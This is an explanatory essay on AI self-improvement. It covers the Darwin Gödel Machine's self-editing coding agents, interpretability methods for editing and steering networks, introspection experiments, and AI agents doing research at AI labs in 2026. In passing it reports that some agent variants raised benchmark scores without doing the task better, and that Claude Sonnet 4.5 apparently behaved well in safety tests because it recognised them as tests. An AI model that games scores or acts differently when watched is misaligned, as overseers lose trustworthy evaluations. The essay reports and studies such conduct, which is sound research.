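Gödel's theorem also limits the machine in principle. Any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to pass over some good rewrites. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, because he thinks people can't do much either when no proof exists. But the history of training recipes suggests they can, since developers adopted gated layers without an explanation of why they help, let alone a proof.

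The Gödel machine therefore combines the two ends of the scale from blind search to deliberate redesign. It accepts a change only based on a complete model of itself, which is more than Yudkowsky required of a seed AI, but it finds its candidates by searching through all possible programs. AlphaEvolve does the opposite, using an informed proposer to generate candidates and a test that requires no understanding to evaluate them.

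### How the Darwin Gödel Machine edits itself

Zhang and colleagues, at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the company Sakana AI, kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself but dropped the proofs. Ren and colleagues explain that language models had made this practical. Earlier self-modifying systems had to search through low-level code or raw weights, while a language model can work with code and plain language, so it has far fewer sensible changes to consider.

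The program is a coding agent, a language model in a scaffold that lets it read, write and run code. The first version was deliberately simple. It ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one that ran commands and one that could only show or overwrite whole files.

An archive holds this agent and its working descendants. To produce a new agent, the system first picks a parent at random, with a probability proportional to

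1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of test tasks the agent has solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the system will choose it almost three times as often. A poor agent has a small chance too, and no agent in the archive drops out unless its score is perfect.

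Next, OpenAI's o1, a separate language model, diagnoses a failure. It receives the parent's code, the record of a task the parent failed, and the tests that the parent's solution didn't pass. It is prompted to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, written as a request to a software engineer. The parent agent then implements the request in a copy of its own code.

The system tests the new agent on ten tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Its score affects how often it becomes a parent, but a low score doesn't exclude it. On one of the two benchmarks, the system tests working agents on 50 more tasks and the strongest agents on another 140.

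People kept everything else fixed. The language models' weights don't change, and the agent can't edit the archive, the rule for choosing parents, the tests or the diagnosis step.

### Scores, costs and transfer

Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two benchmarks, making 80 new agents on each. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects, and the agent must change a project's code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in six languages. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the starting agent and by the best agent from each run. It shows results first with the language model used for testing during the run, then with other models.

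| Benchmark | Language model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 200 tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench, 200 tasks | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, 200 tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

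The SWE-bench gains carried over well to other models, but the Polyglot gains there were only about 1.2 percentage points, or three more exercises solved out of 225. Zhang and colleagues take both sets of results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the Polyglot results are weak evidence for that.

Transfer between the benchmarks was also uneven. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, nearly as many as the agent developed on Polyglot. The agent developed on Polyglot solved only 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. In a further run, an agent developed on Python exercises alone did about as well in the other languages as one developed on exercises in all of them.

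The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 exercises used in the search and 30.7% on the full set. The second figure is fairer, because a search guided by noisy scores favours agents that scored well partly by luck. The SWE-bench sample was larger but narrow. Of its 200 tasks, 153 came from the web framework Django and the rest from two other projects.

OpenHands, the best human-designed open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had checked, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine had therefore roughly caught up with it. The Darwin Gödel Machine began far behind partly because its makers had given it so little to start with.

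The SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing the 41 agents that could still edit code would account for about $14,000 of the total. Yudkowsky had argued that expensive tests make it worthwhile to think before each change. The diagnosis step fits that argument, since one request to o1 costs far less than a $350 test.

OpenAI, which had published SWE-bench Verified in 2024, later audited 138 of its problems that models often failed. It reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. This makes the 50% score hard to interpret as a measure of skill. The rise from 20% to 50% is less affected, because both agents used the same language model and were scored with the same faulty tests. But o1 based its diagnoses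 on failed tests, and faulty tests may have caused some of those failures.

A higher score was also no guarantee of better work, since some variants raised theirs without doing the task any better.

### Redesigns or added tools?

The best SWE-bench agent was six edits away from the starting one. All six edits are ordinary code, so readers can judge what kind of change each one was.

| Edit | Kind of change |
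|---|---|
| Reject a solution that is empty or changes only test files, and try again | An added check |
| Show selected lines of a file | An extended tool |
| Replace an exact piece of text, in place of overwriting the whole file | A tool redesigned |
| Summarise the conversation when it gets too long for the model | A repair |
| Produce up to three solutions, test them and choose one | The workflow redesigned |
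| Show the model its earlier solutions and their test results | An extension of the new workflow |

Only the third and fifth edits change how an existing part works, and those parts are small. The third removed the old way of editing files. Before the fifth, the agent submitted its first acceptable answer; now it generates several and chooses among them, which amounts to a small search inside the agent. None of the six edits resembles a new theory of how an agent should write software.

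Most of the ideas were also familiar. The Polyglot agent gave its editor the commands "str_replace", "insert" and "undo_edit". Anthropic had published an editing tool for Claude in October 2024 that had commands with the same names, so the language model was probably reproducing a design that people had already worked out. The starting program already contained functions for running a project's existing tests and for choosing between tied solutions, but its main routine didn't use them until the fifth edit.

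Some of the gain came from spending more on each task, because three attempts cost more than one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents were more expensive to run, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. Yampolskiy excludes this kind of gain from recursive self-improvement, on the grounds that more memory or faster processors don't make a system better at improving itself. That exclusion applies only partly here, because the agent had to write the code that turned extra attempts into better answers, though a person could have paid for the extra attempts without the agent's help.

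### Removing the self-editing, or the archive

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the system removed or changed. In one version, the starting agent made every edit, so the agents in the archive could get better at coding but the editor could not. Another version had no archive and always edited the latest agent that still worked. A third always edited the agent with the highest score so far. Each score is the best agent's score on the tasks used in the search.

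| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Only the latest agent, no archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Always the highest-scoring agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |

With an editor that never improved, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Self-editing can therefore account for about 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the difference there is probably not just luck. The SWE-bench comparison is weaker because the full run cost more than twice as much as the fixed-editor version, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs on that benchmark.

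A more direct measure of the editor's ability is how often its edits produced a working agent. In the full system, 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 when the starting agent made every edit. The new editing tool is a plausible reason for the difference. The starting agent could change a file only by rewriting all of it, which gets riskier as the file grows. An agent that can replace just a few lines can edit itself more easily.

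The version without an archive is the most informative for Yudkowsky's argument, because it didn't use scores to choose which agents to build on. Each edit came from a language model that had read the code, diagnosed a problem and given a reason for the change. If the models could reliably predict which changes would help, the gains should have built up even without selection. After 80 attempts, the best agent was three points better on SWE-bench and no better on Polyglot. This was a harsh test, since one bad edit would also have made every later one worse, but the models' reasoning evidently wasn't an adequate substitute for selection by score.

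The archive did better than always editing the leading agent, by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues point out that two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents. A search that required improvement at every step would have abandoned that line, whereas a search with an archive can cross shallow fitness valleys. With only 60 tasks, however, a score has a standard error of about six points, so an agent that scored below its parent may not have been worse.

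### Changing how the system improves

Later systems changed parts that Zhang and colleagues had left fixed. In October 2025 Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, published the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses a different rule for choosing parents. They had found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be, so their system pools the results of each agent and all its descendants.

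Suppose one agent solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 20 each, for a pooled rate of 39%. Another agent solves only 25, but its children solve 30 and 32, for a pooled rate of 48%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour the first agent for its higher score, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually favour the second.

On 60 SWE-bench tasks, Wang and colleagues' system scored 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for their run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The difference is two tasks and could easily be chance. The reduction in computing is more convincing, since their system used 517 processor hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. People wrote the new rule too, and the agents can't edit it.

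According to Yu and colleagues, *Hyperagents* (2026), by Zhang and other colleagues, makes the procedure for modifying agents editable as well, and has brought gains in several fields. This matters most outside programming, because the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at editing itself. That assumption is reasonable for coding tasks, but there is no reason to expect an agent that gets better at grading essays to get better at editing its own code.

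Yu and colleagues' own system follows the same approach. One agent improves the code of an optimization method, a program that looks for the lowest value of a function. A second "hyper agent" rewrites the instructions of both agents, including its own. The researchers ran the system for 100 steps with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on three kinds of optimization problem. The resulting methods beat the best existing ones on all three. The researchers report a "performance leap" of 121.7%, 114.7% and 104.3%.

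These figures are probably ratios, so the last means a gain of about 4%. A method's score can't exceed 1, so a true increase of more than 100% would require the best existing method to have scored below one half. In Yu and colleagues' outline of the procedure, the system keeps every change to the agents' instructions, however badly the next method scores. It selects among methods but not among ways of improving them, so the good results don't show that the hyper agent's changes to itself helped.

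### Better tools for the same language model

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only its scaffold. For each candidate change, o1 diagnoses a failed task and the coding agent edits the code based on that diagnosis. Both o1 and the agent's model draw on what people have written about software. An agent enters the archive if it can still edit code, and its test score then affects how often it becomes a parent.

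Whether the system can correctly explain why a change works depends partly on the language models, which generate a reason for every edit, often a sensible one. The archive doesn't record whether those reasons were right, and the run without selection suggests that they predict results poorly.

Unlike most of AlphaEvolve's gains, the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains make the system better at improving itself. An agent with a better editor breaks itself less often, and about a third of the rise on SWE-bench seems to depend on this kind of feedback. This is a modest but real case of what Yudkowsky called strong self-improvement. What EURISKO learned about its own heuristics had a similar but smaller effect.

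The feedback is limited while the language model stays the same, as Zhang and colleagues recognise. A scaffold can help a model use more of its ability, by giving it better tools or a second attempt, but the next change still has to come from the model. They suggest letting a future version rewrite the script that trains its own language model, and say they left this out because of the computing it would require.

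## Changing a trained network by understanding its insides

The Darwin Gödel Machine does not change its language model's weights. A seed AI was supposed to understand the part of itself that does the thinking, which in a language model is the weights. Language models can already read and edit the short program that trains a network, but the trained network's strategies for solving problems "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers", as Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*.

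Researchers have since learned to understand small parts of trained networks and to change the networks' behaviour on purpose. They have had much less success in making a network more capable this way.

### A program that nobody wrote

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their answers. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, compared it on the podcast AXRP (2023) to recovering a program's source code from its compiled machine instructions. The comparison makes the weights sound slightly easier to understand than they are, because a compiled program, unlike a trained network, began as source code that somebody understood.

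A language model couldn't simply read its own weights either. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion weights and can take in about 128,000 tokens at a time. At one token per weight, the weights would fill its input limit about 62,500 times.

Researchers mostly study activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes a text. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A feature is something the network represents there, often as a direction. To find the direction for formal writing, a researcher can run the network on formal and informal texts, average the activations for each group, and subtract the informal average from the formal one. If the formal average were (2, 5, 1) and the informal average were (2, 1, 4), the direction would be (0, 4, −3). Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while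 the network runs should make its writing more formal, and subtracting it should make it less formal. This is called steering, and it doesn't change the weights.

A circuit is a group of components that carry out a computation together. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, published in May 2026, describes one in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. To name the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It represents each number by its position on circles that record the remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. It adds the remainders of 6 and 8 separately on each circle, which gives 0, 4 and 4 on the three smallest. Those remainders also fit 4 and 24, so it needs the largest circle to identify 14. The same neurons help with days of the week and ordinary sums.

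The researchers tested this account by moving the activations around the circles, and the model's answer changed to the month they expected. But they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size, and they call their account "compelling, but incomplete".

### Rewriting one fact

The best-known method for editing weights directly is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They had the model complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. Then they added random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer, Seattle. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring activations from the clean run at one place in the network. If the right answer came back, that place probably carried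 the fact.

In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the activation in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came through the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, with much less coming through attention.

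ROME treats a matrix of weights *W* in one of these layers as a lookup table. The subject produces a key vector *k*, and multiplying it by *W* gives a value vector that represents what the model recalls. To make the key *k*\* return a new value *v*\*, ROME replaces *W* with

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C<sup>−1</sup>k\*)<sup>T</sup> / ((C<sup>−1</sup>k\*)<sup>T</sup>k\*)

The edit uses the matrix *C*, which summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, to change the outputs for those keys as little as possible. If *C* made no difference and all keys had length 1, the edit would not affect a subject whose key was at right angles to the Space Needle's. A subject whose key had a cosine of 0.2 with the Space Needle's would receive a fifth of the change.

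The formula depends on a theory of how the layer stores facts, but nobody knew how to write down the value vector for "located in Paris". Meng and colleagues found it by optimisation, adjusting the vector until the model answered "Paris". ROME therefore uses an understanding of the network to decide where and how to edit it, but relies on search to find the vector to store.

They tested it on 7,500 deliberately false facts. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the model preferred the new answer, and the percentage in which it kept the correct answer for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

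| Method | Original wording | Other wordings | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was clearly better than further training at changing one fact cleanly. But it changes only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model may still name it when asked for a landmark in Seattle. Meng and colleagues meant ROME as a test of their theory, not as a practical way to train models.

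### Finding a fact and choosing where to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the noise test, which locates where a model stores a fact, is a poor guide to where to edit it, though it had seemed obvious that the two places would match. For each of 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the study compared the noise test result at each layer with the success of a ROME edit there. The correlation was −0.13 at the layer ROME normally edits and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the noise test result raised this only to 94.8%.

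ROME's high success rate doesn't fully explain why the noise test predicted so little. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to predict. But the experiments also covered other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and the noise test never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

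Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, since all of them add to the same residual stream. An engineer who knew exactly how the layers interact could presumably predict where an edit would work, but knowing only where a fact is normally stored wasn't enough. The noise test was still useful for a broader question, because it drew attention to the feedforward layers and the last token of the subject. The experiments also covered only short factual statements, and Hase and colleagues think interpretability will probably improve editing at some point.

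### Reading and steering by 2026

Later work moved from single facts to broader habits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, describes persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. Given only a plain-language description of a trait, a program collects the model's activations with and without the trait and subtracts one average from the other. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait, or to steer against it if later training has made it stronger. Researchers have also combined ten vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension.

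In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to know which concepts a model has ready to talk about, even if it never mentions them. At each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations would affect the words the model produces then or later, and averaged this over a thousand texts. This gave them a direction for every word in the model's vocabulary. Their method, called the Jacobian lens, produces a short list of words for a given activation.

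While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the instructions nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They compare the representations to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, where a small part of the brain's activity is available to many processes at once. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic's work was still changing while they discussed it, partly in response to their questions.

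Most of the network's processing lies outside the representations the lens shows, and the basic method misses any concept that takes more than one token to express. The lens shows what the model is working with, which is easier to discover than how the weights produce it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely given up on fully reverse-engineering networks because even a near-complete account still seems far out of reach, as it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions that encode those features overlap. When researchers disable one component, others often compensate, which hides what the disabled component did. Models also increasingly work through long outputs and outside tools, so studying a single pass through the network explains less of what they do.

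The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to approximate each activation as a sum of a few understandable features. The approximations never quite matched the originals, and there was no sign that the error could be eliminated. A much simpler method did better on a practical problem at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in some safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for this awareness. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The method worked even though they understood very little about how the model recognised tests.

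Nanda had made a similar case in July 2025, when he told Robert Wiblin that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still be useful. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the post objected that Newton and Darwin could never have justified their work by results expected within ten years. That is a fair point about where discoveries come from, and DeepMind's team does not rule out that the more ambitious work could succeed. But nobody can yet read a large language model the way a programmer reads code.

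### Can a model notice its own activations?

Yudkowsky's codic modality was meant to let an AI perceive its own code directly. The closest experiments with language models test whether they can perceive their own activations. This is hard to test by conversation alone, because models are trained on a great deal of human writing about inner experience and can easily invent such descriptions.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey at Anthropic got around this problem by changing the activations himself. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he recorded a model's activations when it had to talk about a particular word, such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the resulting vector to the residual stream while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported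 the injection before it mentioned the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. Anthropic's released models produced no false positives in 100 trials without an injection, so their true false-positive rate is probably below about 3%, and the successes are very unlikely to be lucky guesses. Injecting the same vectors also didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions. However, the 20% applies to the best layer and strength of injection, which Lindsey found by trying many. When he asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

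Other researchers have found the same ability in smaller models, but it is fragile. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reports a 20% success rate for Llama 3.1 8B with the original prompt, but performance collapsed when the question was multiple-choice or worded differently. The model was better at judging whether an injection was weak, moderate, strong or very strong, with 70% accuracy compared with 25% for guessing. In *Latent Introspection*, a model's activations showed that it had registered an injection even when it denied this in its answer. Adding accurate information about how introspection works to the prompt raised the model's sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

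In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects injections. Soon after an injection, some features respond to the unusual activity and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise push the model towards answering no. Before its developers trained it on conversations, the model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo, gained the ability to tell the difference only when its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

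This is very different from what Yudkowsky had in mind, because these models only sometimes notice that a concept is unusually active. They are like a programmer who knows that one variable has a strange value but can't see any of the code that uses it.

Models can also be wrong about their own methods. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the answer and separately working out its last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model describes carrying the one, an explanation it evidently learned from text. To find out how it really adds, a model would have to use the same tools as human researchers. DeepMind's team reports that AI agents can already carry out some interpretability investigations.

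### Has an edit made a model more capable?

A seed AI would have to find one of its own mechanisms, see how to improve it, and become better at thinking as a result, not just change its beliefs or manner. Several experiments come close to parts of this.

One of the clearest cases comes from research on introspection. Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse certain requests had also taught them to deny having internal states. When they removed a direction associated with refusal from Gemma, its detection rate for injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. The edit required no further training, and the researchers had predicted its effect from a hypothesis about the mechanism. But the skill is extremely narrow, and the model apparently had most of it already. The edited model also became incoherent when the injections were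 stronger. Adding a small vector raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without extra false positives, but the researchers found that vector by training.

Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard reported a more useful gain in 2023. They found parts of a model whose activity differed between true and false statements, and shifted that activity towards the pattern for true ones. On a test built around common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers from a model called Alpaca rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Again, the edit seems to have brought out knowledge already in the model.

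Gurnee and colleagues used their findings to design a new training method. They reasoned that if a model thinks with things it might say, changing what it would say should change how it thinks. So they trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations when no one interrupted it, and suppressing the new representations removed most of the improvement. This strongly supports their theory, but the improvement was in ethical behaviour and came from training.

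Researchers have also tried building networks from mechanisms they already understood. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small addition network whose circuits handle even rare cases, such as 55555 + 44445, where a carry passes through every digit. The researchers placed this network inside a larger one and trained the combination to subtract as well. The combined network reused many of the addition circuits, but it is far from a general language model.

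Interpretability has probably helped capability most by informing the design of new networks. Researchers at Anthropic found induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In 2022 Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used small tasks based on this behaviour to see why some alternatives to attention were worse at language. They designed a layer that could do the tasks, and a network that combined it with two attention layers slightly outperformed a transformer of similar size. They had to train the new network from scratch.

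None of these experiments produced a measured gain in general capability by understanding a mechanism in a trained language model and editing it. This is weaker evidence against the idea than it might seem, because most interpretability researchers are trying to make models safer or easier to understand, and companies that want more capable models can train them further, which is cheaper. Still, researchers have been able to edit weights precisely since at least 2022, and somebody would probably have found a large gain this way by now if it were easy.

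### Understanding without a better improver

Here, people improve a trained network by changing a few weights or steering its activations as it runs. They choose what to change based on measurements and theories of what particular components do, though they often use optimisation to work out the details. They test the changed model on reworded questions and unrelated tasks, and accept the change if it has the intended effect and does little damage elsewhere.

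These researchers often know more about why a change works than most people who improve training recipes. They can predict that steering along a number circle will change a month, or that removing a direction will make a model more likely to report an injection. But each explanation covers only a small part of the network, and Hase and colleagues' results show that even with a correct account of that part, researchers may not know where to make the change.

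These gains haven't made the improver much better at making further improvements. Each discovery helps people make others, as earlier work on number circles helped Goodfire find the addition circuit, but this is only weak self-improvement. A model that detects more injected concepts doesn't get any better at redesigning its weights as a result.

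## AI agents doing AI research at the laboratories in 2026

Interpretability researchers have made trained networks only slightly more capable by editing them. AI companies have had more success giving language models the work of human researchers, such as writing training code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. A research agent is a language model that does this work inside a scaffold, much like the coding agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. By late 2026, agents were doing much of the work of AI research at Anthropic, and its models were probably improving much faster as a result. The agents mostly contributed competent, cheap experiments, and people still chose nearly all the goals.

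### An experiment every five minutes

The laboratories publish few details of their agents' daily work. However, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, released a small public version called autoresearch in March 2026. It is a 630-line script, according to VentureBeat. A person writes instructions in plain English and gives the agent a program that trains a small language model. The agent then repeats this cycle:

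1. It reads the program and the results so far, and decides what to change.
2. It edits the program and saves the new version.
3. It trains a new model from scratch for five minutes.
4. It measures how many bits per byte the model needs to predict text it hasn't seen. Lower is better.
5. If this beats the best result so far, the agent builds on the new version. Otherwise it goes back to the old one. It logs the result either way.

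The time limit lets the agent compare very different changes, such as a larger network and a new optimizer, on equal terms. It also makes the agent reject any change that pays off only in longer runs. Garry's List, a blog, puts the rate at about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight. One user's account, *I Let Karpathy's AutoResearch Agent Run Overnight!* (Nekkalapu, 2026), reports more than 40 in a single night.

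### Twenty changes out of seven hundred

Karpathy left an agent working for about two days on nanochat, his program for training a small chat model cheaply. He reported that it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that lowered the loss. These still helped when he applied them to a network twice as deep, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. A chart he published with autoresearch covers a shorter run, in which the agent kept 15 of 83 changes.

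Some of these improvements could be luck. If none of the 83 changes had any effect and the results varied only by chance, the first would have a one in two chance of beating the starting program, the second a one in three chance of beating the best so far, and so on. That adds up to about four false improvements in 83 runs, or six in 700. The agents kept many more than this, and the test on a deeper network is even better evidence.

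Karpathy described six of the changes from the longer run.

| What the agent changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Added a missing multiplier, because attention was spread too thinly over earlier tokens | Repair of an oversight |
| Added a restraint on the size of one group of weights, which had none | Repair of an oversight |
| Let attention look further back in the text | Tuning |
| Adjusted how AdamW averages past gradients | Tuning |
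| Adjusted how strongly training shrinks the weights over time | Tuning |
| Adjusted the random starting weights | Tuning |

None of the six is a new idea about how to train a network, and Karpathy said this wasn't yet groundbreaking research. But he had missed all six when he tuned the program by hand. The two repairs are the sort of thing a good colleague finds by reading the code.

Tuning may not need a language model. In 2026, Fabio Ferreira and colleagues used autoresearch to compare language models with standard search methods that use no knowledge of neural networks. When both could change only a fixed list of settings, the standard methods did better. An agent that could edit the code freely came much closer to matching them, even though it ran on a fairly small open model. Pelleriti and colleagues had earlier found much the same in systems like AlphaEvolve, where the language model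 supplied useful structure but was inefficient at choosing numbers.

Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to use a "swarm" of agents that tune small models and promote the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones, with people contributing "on the edges" if they like (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's researchers developed SmolLM3 in the same way, but without the swarm.

### What the laboratories measure

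Anthropic gives each new Claude model a test that resembles autoresearch. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

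The size of these gains depends heavily on how slow the code was to begin with, and Anthropic warns against reading them as real training speedups. AlphaEvolve made a routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, but experts had already optimised that routine. Comparing models is more informative because they all started from the same code. But it doesn't show how Claude found the improvements, since a model that saw at once where the program wasted time could score the same as one that tried a thousand rewrites.

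According to the same document, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI.

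People's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work may be unreliable. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may not have become any better at judging their own speed.

In September Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude reached that level for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated with people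 on more than 90% of the work, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate work done by AI and the lack of a standard method. The index measures who carries out a task after somebody has decided it's worth doing, so at AL4 a person can choose every goal and Claude still leads. Part of the rise may also come from work that nobody would have done before. In April, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of errors, a job the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

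OpenAI's "Research acceleration", also from September 2026, says the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is based on OpenAI's own measurements, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. The company's next goal, set for March 2028, is an AI researcher, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes as a model that can advance deep learning and alignment.

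### An outside estimate of the speedup

METR examined Anthropic's research for about 11 weeks from August to October 2026, with access to staff and to unreleased models' scores, and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express reports that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Overall, it judges that the pace has roughly doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

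Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI would make research about 1.7 times as fast.

That is far below Anthropic staff's own estimates. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, but they could be roughly right even if the overall speedup is modest. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 45% of the work and did nothing for the rest, the work as a whole would go 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic says that its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, so review has become a bottleneck.

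The 26% of work that Claude leads can't account for the speedup by itself either. Even if that work took no time, the research as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The rest of the speedup would have to come from work that people and Claude do together, which fits what Anthropic's researchers told METR about relying mainly on AI assistance.

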